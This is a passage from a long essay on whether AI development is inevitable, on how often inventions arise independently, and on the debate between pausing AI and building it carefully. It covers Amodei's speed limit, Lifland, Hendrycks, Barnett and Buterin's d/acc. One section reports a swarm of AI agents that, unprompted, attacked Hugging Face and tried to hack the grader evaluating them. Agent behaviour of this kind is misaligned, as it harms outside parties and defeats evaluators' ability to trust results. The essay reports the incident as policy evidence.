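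Bostrom also proposed differential technology development, and the two ideas are consistent. If every important capability eventually arrives, the order of arrival is one of the main things left to influence. That order can vary widely even when some inventions depend on others. For example, if two separate lines of research have five inventions each, and each invention requires the one before it in its line, the ten inventions can still arrive in 252 different orders. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago makes the same point against the Mechanize essay, observing that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields.

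### Competition as the force behind the path

Prerequisites explain why some inventions cannot come early, but not why a society would adopt an invention it dislikes. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist now at Google DeepMind, proposed an answer in 2015. Critics mostly use "technological determinism" to dismiss an opponent, so he first sorted out what people mean by it. Some mean that technology develops independently of what people intend, and others mean that it shapes society. A person can accept either claim without the other. The Mechanize essay is mostly about the first, while Marx's remark about the hand-mill and the feudal lord is about the second.

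Dafoe called his mechanism military-economic adaptationism. Societies differ in the technologies and institutions they adopt, and some of these bring more wealth or military power. States that have them can conquer, coerce or outcompete states that lack them, and the threatened states may copy them to survive. Over time, the technologies and institutions that compete well spread, even if hardly anyone wanted them. For example, American warships arrived in Japan in 1853 to demand that it open its ports, and within about twenty years a new government was building railways and a conscript army.

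Most states rely on technology invented abroad. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of this technology, because they fear attack or coercion. This supports the part of Dafoe's mechanism in which threatened states copy their rivals. It is less relevant to whether anyone would have invented the technology in the first place.

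The mechanism also allows determinists and their opponents to both be right, at different scales. Competition between states works slowly and acts on large differences, so over a century and across many countries it may leave little choice about whether armies mechanise. Within one country and one decade, people can still choose which machines to build, who owns them and what rules apply. Evidence of such choices in one company's records therefore doesn't refute a trend across two centuries. Dafoe treated his mechanism as a special case of a broader theory of selection, which also covers cases where users' values and interests decide which design wins.

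On this account, how fixed the path is depends on how strong the competition is. A state that gives up a useful technology alone falls behind its competitors, but if all the serious competitors give it up together, none of them does. Agreements to do so will therefore be fragile, because each party could gain by cheating, and the account does not settle whether inspection and punishment can remove that gain. Competition also eliminates bad choices only after a state has made them. If an uncontrolled AI would destroy both the state that built it and that state's rivals, competition could still push states into building it, and none of them would survive to choose differently.

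### How often people invent the same thing

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 simultaneous discoveries in an article that asked whether inventions are inevitable, and in 1961 Robert Merton counted 261. The legal scholar Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that almost every significant new technology was invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time. But a list of simultaneous discoveries cannot show how common they are, because its compilers leave out the inventions that only one person made.

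Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that measure how often separate researchers make the same discovery. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were on average halfway through, the chance of this happening over a whole project was about 2.5 percent. A study of structural biology, where researchers must deposit their results in a shared database, found that more than one team had worked on 2.9 percent of proteins. About 0.02 percent of American patents involved simultaneous invention, even if every dispute over who invented first is counted as a case of it.

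These rates imply that most ideas would go unpublished for at least twenty years if their original discoverers missed them. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 percent chance of publishing a given idea each year, the chance that nobody does so in twenty years is 54 to 67 percent. Important ideas attract many more people, however. The most popular cluster of proteins in the biology data drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical one. If the annual chance is 10 percent, the chance that an idea goes undiscovered for twenty years falls to 12 percent. Clancy concludes that somebody else would probably find the major ideas, but not the minor ones that branch off from them.

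The record of major inventions fits that picture. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter examined about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 that Wikipedia's editors had listed as historically important. He found more than one plausibly independent attempt or workable description for 105 of them, or 55 percent. For 72, or 38 percent, at least two efforts had succeeded or nearly succeeded. That is far above Clancy's rates but well below Lemley's "almost all". Potter had to judge which efforts were independent, since inventors often knew something of one another's work. Thomas Hancock, for example, developed his process for vulcanising rubber after getting a sample of Charles Goodyear's. But the count may understate how many inventions would have been made without the first inventor, because rivals often give up once somebody succeeds.

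War offers a rough test of what happens when scientists cannot copy one another. Clancy describes a study which found that citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 percent during the First World War, and that the titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year until the war ended. Soviet and American mathematicians also specialised in different things during the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then asked a Soviet colleague and found that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. But the arrival of many Soviet ideas after 1990 had no clear large effect on the overall quality of American mathematics, perhaps because both sides had already found the most important results.

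How soon inventions appear once they become possible is a separate question. Potter has also used the AI model Claude to estimate the earliest feasible date for a wide range of inventions. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that most could not have come much earlier than they did, though the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete arrived very late. The aeroplane counts as nearly on time. Light, powerful engines made powered flight feasible in the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Fifteen years is a short lag in the history of technology, but most people who want to slow AI down would be very happy with a delay that long.

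Étienne Fortier-Dubois has drawn a tech tree with over 1,550 technologies and more than 1,700 connections between them. He writes in the magazine Asterisk that some dates surprised him. Glass-blowing is about 2,000 years old and water clocks at least 3,500, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after the first mechanical clocks. Some connections would also have been hard to foresee. Scotch tape, invented in 1930, enabled physicists to isolate graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in 2004. He thinks nobody can extrapolate from the tree to the next big technology, which counts against Heilbroner's optimism about prediction. The tree can't show how much of this history was necessary, since it includes only technologies that people did invent. The historian Thomas Misa, quoted in The Convivial Society's *Resistance Is Futile*, warns that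 people see the results and wrongly assume that there was no other path to the present.

For AI, this evidence favours the determinists on capabilities. Thousands of well-funded people are looking for ways to build more capable models, so if one laboratory missed an important method, another would probably find it. Safety techniques may be more likely to be missed. Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk of this are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people work on them in the meantime.

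But Bell and Gray were both trying to patent the telephone, and no government was trying to stop them. Nearly all the evidence on simultaneous invention comes from technologies that people were free to pursue and wanted to profit from. It shows that one inventor who abstains makes little difference to whether an invention appears, but it doesn't show whether governments acting together could stop it. In the Mechanize argument, only the step about substitutes and failed prohibitions addresses that question.

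### The wheel in Mexico

Luke Drago replied to the essay point by point. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI models tailored to individual people, so he has a commercial stake in the opposite view. He calls the Mechanize view "technocalvinism", after the doctrine that God decides who is saved before they are born. His best historical case is the wheel, which the essay lists among the things that separate civilisations all came to have. The peoples of ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys, and the Maya built a straight, paved road more than sixty miles long, but none of them used carts.

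Historians often explain this by the lack of animals to pull a cart. Drago answers that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas of South America had llamas but used them only as pack animals. But The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, cautions that anyone who says an invention could have come earlier must check every part, material and manufacturing process, because an invention has to be practical as well as possible. Even if llamas could pull a cart, it might have been useless on a mountain path. Drago's case still shows that many centuries can pass between knowing a principle and using it.

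The Aztecs' lack of carts is also awkward for the theory that competition forces societies to adopt useful technologies. The Aztecs fought their neighbours constantly, and an army that moved its supplies by cart might have had an advantage over one that used porters. Either carts were not worth much in that terrain, or competition failed to make the Aztecs adopt a useful technology. A determinist can always choose the first explanation. Drago's main charge is that no possible history could prove the thesis wrong if every technology people adopted counts as decisive and every technology they declined counts as unimportant.

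The charge is fair against the essay as written, but the essay could answer it by specifying in advance which technologies offer an overwhelming advantage and how long a prohibition would have to last to count against its argument. Human cloning shows why both are needed. The essay can reasonably set cloning aside because the benefits would come slowly, but it never says how long people would have to go without cloning before the case did count. The prediction about AI has the same gap, since it gives no date for full automation and so no delay could refute it.

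Drago also accuses them of shifting from the claim that all technologies emerge when conditions are right to the claim that only decisive ones do. This criticism seems less fair, because the first claim is about what happens when nobody interferes and the second is about what happens when somebody does. Their argument depends on both claims, and there is much less evidence for the second.

The comparison between Spain and the Aztecs has further problems. Europeans got the zero from India, through Arabic mathematics, rather than inventing it independently. People in Mesopotamia were writing more than two thousand years before anyone in Mexico was. In 1519 Spain had oceangoing ships, steel and guns, and the Aztecs did not. The two societies had converged on farming, cities and kings, but the technologies they did not share helped determine which of them survived.

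### Decisive individuals

Other critics of the essay think that history depends too much on a few people and moments for any path to be fixed. Their most common example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when the early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. Had he reported an attack, his superiors might have ordered a nuclear response. These critics argue that if such moments occur throughout history, small differences should accumulate and two runs of history should diverge.

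Small differences don't always accumulate, though. If Bell had fallen ill in 1876, Gray would have had a telephone ready, and history would soon have looked much the same. Chance matters most when few people can act and a mistake cannot be undone, as with Petrov. His judgement affected how an existing technology was used, so it isn't evidence of whether the Soviet Union could have gone without nuclear weapons. But it does suggest that what people did with these weapons wasn't inevitable, even if their invention was.

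The history of printing is a similar example, though it doesn't depend on one person's actions. Movable type had very different consequences in China and Europe because the societies differed. Chinese printers had it centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but casting and sorting thousands of characters was laborious, and the method had much less effect there than in Europe, where an alphabet needed only a few dozen letters.

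### What follows if somebody will build it eventually

Kevin Kelly, who writes about technology at The Technium, separates two senses of "inevitable". In the first, an invention only has to exist once, and he thinks almost anything that can be built, including jetpacks, is inevitable in this sense. In the second, people have to adopt the invention widely, which happens to few inventions. The Mechanize argument depends on the second sense, since a single automated company would not transform the economy. This gives governments more ways to intervene than the first sense implies, because they can tax, license or forbid the use of a technology whose invention they failed to prevent.

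Even wide adoption can be inevitable in the long run without its date being fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance each year that somebody builds AI able to do every job, and that restrictions would cut this to 3 percent. Over a century, the chance is above 99.9 percent without restrictions and about 95 percent with them, so a determinist could call the outcome inevitable either way. Over ten years, the chance is about 65 percent without restrictions and 26 percent with them. Lifland wants many years of slowdown for safety research, so he could accept that such AI is inevitable within a century and still want the restrictions.

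If a technology will eventually be invented, that does count heavily against any plan that requires nobody ever to build it. A permanent ban would have to survive every war and change of government, and if Bostrom is right that neglected technologies keep getting easier to develop, it would also have to get stricter over time. Advocates of a pause therefore need to say what people should accomplish before it ends. The evidence from simultaneous invention also means a company that quits the field and does nothing else should not expect to prevent anything.

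It doesn't follow that the company should join in. Drago points out that very few people can advance the most capable models, which is why Meta reportedly offered one researcher $1 billion, then $1.5 billion when he refused. If talent is that scarce, people who stay away slow the field, at least for a while. Mechanize acts as though this were true. Its essay ends by inviting software engineers to help accelerate the inevitable, which makes sense only if their work would make it happen sooner.

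Competition may encourage some safeguards and discourage others. Customers and governments will often pay for AI that follows instructions and doesn't leak their data, so some safety features would probably appear however history went. Precautions that cost the developer money and mainly protect outsiders have no such support, and Amodei's case for building AI carefully at the frontier depends on developers being able to influence whether they are adopted. For his case to work, powerful AI must be inevitable, since otherwise Anthropic could do more good by helping to stop it, but its design must not be, since otherwise it would make no difference who built it. The record of simultaneous invention doesn't rule out that combination. But the competition between companies that supposedly makes powerful AI inevitable also rewards a developer for leaving out any precaution its customers won't pay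 for.

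## Pausing AI or building it carefully

Amodei's answer to this difficulty is that a careful company can change what its rivals want to do. Pause advocates doubt it. They rely instead on governments acting together, which Amodei doubts in turn. In his essays of September and November 2026, Amodei makes roughly this case for building frontier AI:

1. AI brings serious risks, and their size depends heavily on how people build it.
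2. Others will build powerful AI anyway, including authoritarian states, so a careful company that stays out prevents very little.
3. A careful developer at the frontier can change how its rivals build.
4. The good it does this way outweighs the harm it does by speeding up the field.
5. With the right choices, developers and governments can make the risks very small.

The case for a pause, in a form that both MIRI and Lifland could accept, is shorter:

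1. If people build superintelligence before they know how to make it safe, the result will probably be catastrophic.
2. At the present pace, they will build it before they know how.
3. Governments can stop them together, for long enough to find out.
4. The extra safety is worth the delay to the benefits of AI.

Amodei thinks that nobody can do much about whether powerful AI arrives, but that a company can influence its design. Pause advocates think that companies cannot make the design safe in time, but that governments can stop AI development altogether. MIRI's argument depends on governability in only one of the five key claims listed in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). The first four are about the machines: AI will not stop at human ability, it will pursue goals, the goals will be the wrong ones, and building such an AI would be lethal. The fifth is about what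 people can make governments do: a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert the catastrophe.

Amodei's pessimism is political, while MIRI's is mostly technical, because MIRI thinks even a company with no competitors would lack a safe method for building AI. Both could be right, in which case neither pausing AI nor building it carefully would work.

### Changing how rivals build

Amodei's main evidence that Anthropic's example influences rivals is that recruits tell those companies why they chose Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but warns that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever practice it is known for, leading rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it. His larger objection is that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races at once, one towards superintelligence and one towards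 higher safety standards. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even the industry's best standards are woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes that setting an example still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead, so Anthropic could presumably give up some speed and keep some of its influence.

The recruiting story also supports a weaker claim than Amodei needs. Rivals will readily copy an inexpensive practice to attract sought-after researchers, but holding back a profitable model for several months is expensive, and a company that did so would worry about what others were doing in the meantime. Amodei seems to accept this, because he now asks for laws and coordination as well. In September he wrote that some of the most useful forms of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need government support.

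Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and he denies that anything about AI's future is inevitable. But he does not think Anthropic should set the pace for the industry, because it was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public when Amodei called for slower development. A limit that binds every company also tends to protect whichever is ahead when it begins. Amodei says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers would not have to sacrifice "commercial advantage" to do safety work, and a suspicious reader will see a motive there. But any workable limit must keep careful companies from losing ground to careless ones, so an honest proposal would have the same feature.

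### A speed limit without a pause

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when campaigners proposed one in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems, he says, would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. In his view, researchers can learn an almost endless amount from current models about how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend).

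Two developments persuaded Amodei to ask for that time. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do a growing share of the work of building their successors. He fears this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked them to attack it, and doing so was unrelated to their task. The agents also tried to hack the "grader" evaluating them. Amodei reports similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic.

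His September plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November he added an outline of possible American legislation, which would let the government block training inside a company as well as commercial releases. The outline also includes what he calls a speed limit. In the passage Lifland quotes, a company with a significantly more capable new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The wait is meant to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention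 or understanding.

A company could obey this rule and still train new models, sell them and do research with its older ones, so it would lose far less than it would under a pause. The rule would apply to a handful of companies under one government and would not need China's consent. A delay of a few months might also fit within the American lead, which Amodei wants to protect with export controls on chips. He therefore appears to believe a government can slow its own companies by months, but that nobody can stop AI development worldwide for years.

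That position is consistent, but it makes feasibility a matter of degree. Amodei's reason for calling a pause infeasible also applies to the speed limit, though less strongly, because Chinese developers can use every month that American ones spend waiting. He accepts giving them a few months, but not more. Someone who thought the American lead was bigger, or that China was more willing to slow down, could use the same reasoning to support a much longer halt.

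The speed limit may also be too weak to gain the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Lifland's group estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement in the models, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. For the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, the group estimates delays of about two and four weeks, respectively. If the effect stayed roughly proportional, delaying white-collar automation by a year would take a waiting period of six or seven months. Amodei's other proposals might add to the delay, and the agency could extend the wait, though each extension would use up more of the lead.

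Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe in safe AI, but this promise would not apply if safe AI were possible and developers lacked the time to build it. Suppose safe AI would take ten years to build, but a rival will build an unsafe one in two. Anthropic would have no reason to stop under the promise, because it could still correctly believe that safe AI was possible. This is exactly the situation Lifland fears. Amodei makes the promise in a parenthesis and doesn't say there what evidence would change his mind or who would judge that evidence. His embedded evaluators could help, because outsiders would see some of the same evidence as the company.

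### Lifland's reply

Lifland supports several of Amodei's proposals, including the evaluators and mandatory testing, but disagrees mainly about how long alignment research will take. He does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI does much of the research. He therefore wants a slowdown longer than the American lead over China, which probably requires an international deal. He reads Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown could be enough, though he acknowledges that Amodei never quite says so.

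Much of this depends on whether safety work would take longer than the American lead over China. If it needs less time, American companies can slow down by themselves and still finish first. If it needs more, they must reach an agreement with China, find some way to hold China back, or accept a higher risk. Even Amodei's year or two may be too long for a purely domestic slowdown. A lead of nine months, for example, would be at least three months too short.

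If China insists on racing, Lifland would fall back on developing slowly while staying ahead, which resembles what Amodei already recommends. In that case they disagree mainly about what to do first. Lifland would halt and then negotiate, while Amodei would start by slowing development at home and treat a deal with China as desirable but uncertain.

The order matters because a failed attempt at a pause uses up some of the lead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the United States leads by nine months and halts for six while China carries on, and then talks collapse. The United States has only three months of its lead left for careful development. In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026) explains why a lead might be more useful later. Careful companies that could not get a global pause would stop together near the end of the race, when they had AI close to superintelligence, and use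 their lead to do alignment research on it and with its help. Lifland can reply that an early halt makes a deal more likely by showing China that the United States is serious. Whether that justifies losing six months of the lead depends on how China's leaders would interpret the halt, and nobody has much evidence about that.

Alexander also writes that until about 2023, people who worked on AI safety mostly thought a global pause had little chance, so they prepared to make good use of a lead. After ChatGPT made the public take notice, they concluded that a pause was more politically feasible than they had expected, so they put more effort into achieving one. He now thinks they have gone too far. He criticizes "SURA" (Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness), the view that careful companies must stop even if others will race on without them.

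Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objects that this is the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In his version, one frontier company stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody follows. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else. Such a pause limits the damage if it fails, and it tests the claim that others will build AI anyway. The result would be hard to interpret, however, because a rival might need months to decide whether to follow, and Irving himself observes that companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence about one another's intentions.

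Very short forecasts make an international pause more urgent but harder to arrange. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Nikola Jurkovic (2026) writes that superintelligence could arrive around early 2028 unless something slows it. He argues that in many of the cases where the leading company fails to solve alignment, avoiding catastrophe would take a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. He recommends pressuring AI companies and the state of California, and would lobby the federal government for a pause only after an incident roughly ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. A treaty is not among his main recommendations, which makes sense given his forecast, because a year leaves little time to negotiate one.

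### Is coordination as hard as people assume?

In her April post, *An easy coordination problem*, Grace challenged the assumption that the heads of the AI companies could not arrange a pause if they wanted one. She granted that an ordinary person would face obstacles, but pointed out that the four heads include a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, and "one of the most gifted social maneuverers in the world". She did not feel they were trying their hardest.

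In September they jointly supported slower development, which answered a small part of her question by showing that they could at least agree in public. Two days later, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026), President Trump rejected calls for greater oversight of AI. The companies could still slow down voluntarily, but without him they would struggle to make rules that bind everyone, and they have no authority over China. The talents Grace lists do not remove those obstacles. But she is right that the lack of an agreement is weak evidence that one is infeasible when the people best placed to make it have hardly tried.

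Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, takes an intermediate position in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026). He argues that anyone who admits that survival might require a slowdown, but refuses to prepare for one, is in effect planning to die if it does. He wants people to start "building the brakes", meaning the ability to slow or stop AI development if stronger evidence of danger appears. He is fairly pessimistic about regulation within one country and somewhat more so about international agreement, but he thinks political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world.

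The means to pause AI development can be worth building even if nobody is likely to use them. Suppose there is a one in five chance that leaders will want to stop AI within a few years. That is too low to plan on a pause, but if they do want one, a lack of inspectors or legal powers could prevent it. Preparing for a pause requires giving up much less than halting development does, so people can support it with less confidence that AI can be governed. Amodei and Lifland could both support much of this work while disagreeing about whether to stop now.

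### Hendrycks's change of position

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, has moved from advocating deterrence to supporting a pause. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expected a state's bid for AI dominance to provoke its rivals into sabotaging the project, by cyberattack or even by bombing data centres, and hoped this threat would restrain every state. They considered a moratorium implausible because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

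On November 18, 2026, at the New York Times' DealBook Summit, Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, reports that he had once favoured narrow technical rules, but after years of resistance from the companies he now saw a need for "a more blunt intervention". He also thought politicians had room to discuss a pause openly in Washington, because the American midterm elections had shown how strongly voters felt about AI.

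The midterms raised his estimate of what American politicians could do, and the companies' resistance lowered his estimate of what milder rules could achieve. These reasons fit a change of mind about political feasibility much better than a change of mind about how dangerous AI is. In 2023 his organisation had already published a statement, signed by many leading AI researchers, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Distrust of the developers may also have contributed, since he said on the panel that Anthropic had no safety plan.

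However, American voters' views do not resolve Hendrycks's earlier objection that China's armed forces might not give up dangerous capabilities and that a secret project might go undetected. He could combine the two strategies by using the threat of sabotage to enforce an international pause, but the political change he described on the panel was in the United States. That change makes an American halt more likely but does little to increase the chance that China would join.

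Hendrycks's proposal also addresses Amodei's complaint that a pause would sacrifice the benefits of AI. It would exempt narrow models such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and let companies keep selling access to their existing models. Hendrycks added that most frontier companies have few people working on healthcare, in some cases one or none, because their revenue comes from coding. This argument is weaker than the exemptions, because hospitals and drug companies could use a powerful general model for medical work however few people its developer assigned to healthcare. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if the cures depend on models more capable than today's, an indefinite pause would still delay them.

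### Three objections to a pause

Critics of a pause may object that it would fail, that it would succeed only through intrusive surveillance, or that it would be so effective that it never ended. People often merge these objections, although better enforcement would address the first and could make the third more serious. Barnett raised all three in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023).

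Barnett explained why a pause might fail by comparing it to efforts to stop tax havens. Governments broadly agree that they would all collect more revenue if no country undercut the others with very low taxes, and they have tried several times to prevent this. Tax havens persist because each one attracts money from abroad. A country that broke an AI pause might gain far more, perhaps becoming richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. Barnett concluded that a long pause would need very strong global coordination and probably a world government, which might have to go to war with countries that refused to join.

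The comparison with tax havens assumes that a country that breaks the pause benefits from doing so. But a government that builds AI it cannot control could destroy itself, a risk that tax havens do not face. How strongly governments are tempted to cheat therefore depends on how dangerous they think AI is. Barnett put the danger fairly low, so he expected the temptation to be strong. Leaders who agreed with MIRI would see much less to gain from cheating.

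Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink who now runs Science Corporation, said on the DealBook panel that enforcing a ban on AI training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Barnett had given a reason to expect this if a ban lasted long enough. He estimated in 2023 that people might eventually train human-level AI with about a million dollars' worth of computation at 2023 prices. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, so even if an international ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, prices would return to their old level within about a decade. Better algorithms reduce the cost further, and researchers find many of them through small experiments. To stop that research, a government would have to monitor and police the exchange of ideas, which people usually consider free speech.

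Barnett illustrated where this might lead with a passage by Bostrom in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to a computer system, and officers in monitoring stations watch anyone whose behaviour looks suspicious. Barnett argued that pause advocates would need something similar to keep a pause going for more than a few decades, though he admitted he was uncertain even about that. He did not accuse them of wanting such a system.

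Because training is getting cheaper, this is a serious objection to a pause of thirty years, which might need a great deal of intrusion, but a much weaker one to a pause of two years, which might need little. Hendrycks wants to stop only the biggest training runs, and only a few companies can afford those today, so inspectors could begin with large data centres and leave private homes alone. Surveillance would have to expand as smaller amounts of computation became dangerous. Carlsmith also thinks that algorithmic research is much harder to monitor than access to chips, and that as algorithms improve, more can be done with any computing power that escapes the controls.

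Hodak grants that a determined state could enforce a pause, but objects to the surveillance it would require. In the threshold calculation, that surveillance makes a successful pause less valuable, so an attempt would need a higher chance of success to be justified. Some people would accept the surveillance. Barnett himself agreed that a global police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe was clearly imminent, but in 2023 he found the arguments that one was imminent abstract and short of evidence about how real AI systems behave. The Hugging Face attack provides some of that evidence, but the break-in did little damage and is far from showing that a catastrophe is imminent.

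Barnett, who worries that a pause would last too long, assumes that AI development can be governed. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would impose open-ended restrictions that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. Such restrictions could begin as temporary ones. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a plan to abandon it altogether. Regulators might also demand proof that an AI system was safe, which nobody could supply if the main fear was that the system might be hiding its intentions. If computing power had accumulated during the pause, ending the pause could cause a sudden jump in capabilities, which would give governments a reason to keep extending it.

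A critic can consistently fear both that a pause will collapse and that it will last forever, as long as they treat these as separate possibilities and don't predict both for the same pause. Barnett could also avoid the contradiction by distinguishing lengths of time, since he thought ten years of restriction fairly plausible and more than a few decades unlikely without a police state. But a critic who puts the chance of an effective pause near zero can't also treat the danger of a permanent one as a major reason to oppose it, because the chance of being trapped in an effective pause would also be near zero.

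The LessWrong user wolajacy argues for a version of this objection that needs less enforcement. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026) attributes AI progress to the falling cost of computing and a huge rise in investment. Because the investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets, wolajacy argues, a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long period in which money and interest dry up. Governments would need to stop AI only once, because investors would then stay away. wolajacy still assumes that governments can bring about the halt, but is pessimistic about whether anyone could start development again, and considers never building superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

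The argument supports a long delay better than it supports never restarting. If the price of computing kept halving every two to three years, the same computation would be roughly 100 to 1,000 times cheaper after twenty years, and developers could restart with far less investment. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Grace rates the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time as low, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares those who worry about it to a person on fire who refuses water for fear of never getting warm again. She also argues that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation.

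Grace may be right that people would want to restart, but countries might also have to agree that restarting is safe. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", or halting progress, from "green-lighting", which means approving the next step once developers have made it safe enough. Officials from several countries would find it hard to evaluate a new model without learning the algorithms and other secrets behind it, and governments may refuse to share those with rivals. He warns that giving one international body these decisions could also concentrate power. An agreement that covered only when to stop would be easier to negotiate, but its members would have to settle the terms for restarting later, perhaps while some were already cheating.

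## Defensive acceleration and open models

Defensive acceleration (d/acc) and open release both try to avoid relying on a few powerful people. Vitalik Buterin complains that too many plans for saving the world give a small group sweeping, secretive power and trust them to use it well. A body that approves each new AI model for the whole world is close to what he most wants to avoid. Advocates of d/acc and open release tend to doubt that any authority can control the pace of AI for long, or that it should. They disagree about what else people can steer. Supporters of d/acc rely on steering the direction of development, whereas supporters of open release care mainly about access, and some of them think nobody can control that either.

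### Which technologies count as defensive

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), published a month after Andreessen's manifesto, Buterin agreed with Andreessen that technology had done immense good and that even a ten-year delay would do great harm. But he argued that people have to choose the direction of progress, because the pursuit of profit alone won't lead to a good one. He wrote that the ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. He also argued that solar panels improved because decades of concern about the climate led companies and governments to fund the research, not because they were the next step on a tech tree.

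He calls a technology defensive if it makes protection easier relative to attack. Against disease, he lists air filters, ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs, cheap tests, and vaccines that people could make locally. Against war and disaster, he wants infrastructure that works without long supply chains, such as the Starlink satellite service that kept Ukraine connected. To protect computers, he lists operating systems that contain an intruder and security chips in phones. He also includes tools against fraud and falsehood, where people often disagree about who the attacker is. One of his favourites is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that favours corrections that users across the political spectrum approve of.

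Buterin wants these defences to work without a powerful protector. He argues that Switzerland can leave a lot of power to its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, people tend to end up ruled by whoever is strongest. He therefore sees better defence as good for democracy as well as safety.

Differential technology development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002, also includes slowing dangerous technologies down. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes several ways to reduce a technology's risks with another technology. A safety technology changes the dangerous one, as a catalytic converter does by cleaning a car's exhaust. A defensive technology protects people without changing it, as an air filter does for a family living beside the road. A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk,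 as an electric motor does when it replaces the engine. The order in which these technologies arrive is important, because a filter that comes ten years after the traffic gives the family no protection during those years.

Buterin describes d/acc as a rebranding of this idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. In 2023, however, he offered few proposals for slowing down.

### Distrust of authority, and two brakes

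This was partly because Buterin thinks the danger often comes from the centre. Governments paid for research on making viruses more dangerous, which he thinks may have caused the Covid pandemic, and the World Health Organization took years to accept that the virus was airborne. Tyranny has also been limited by rulers' need for many people to watch the population and fight for them. Buterin fears that if AI did both, a board of five could subjugate a whole country. He also expects governments to exempt their own armed forces from any safety law, although he considers armed forces the most likely source of a catastrophe.

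He also ran nine polls on social media about highly advanced AI. In every one, most respondents preferred delaying it by ten years for everybody to letting a single company, government or international body have it ten years early. People who answer a cryptocurrency founder's polls are not a representative sample of the public, but the result led him to wonder whether banning extremely advanced AI research, and requiring the models that remained legal to be open, might be more popular than licensing a few developers.

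Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, wrote that the most compelling objection he had heard came from critics worried about AI safety, who told him that defence would come too late if superintelligence was only a few years away. He answered with two measures, the milder of which is legal liability. He would place it first on the users of AI, then on the companies that deploy or develop it, and perhaps on the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over to do catastrophic harm. A data-centre operator who might have to pay for harm done with a hijacked machine has a reason to secure it, so the rule would encourage defence without officials choosing which defences people build.

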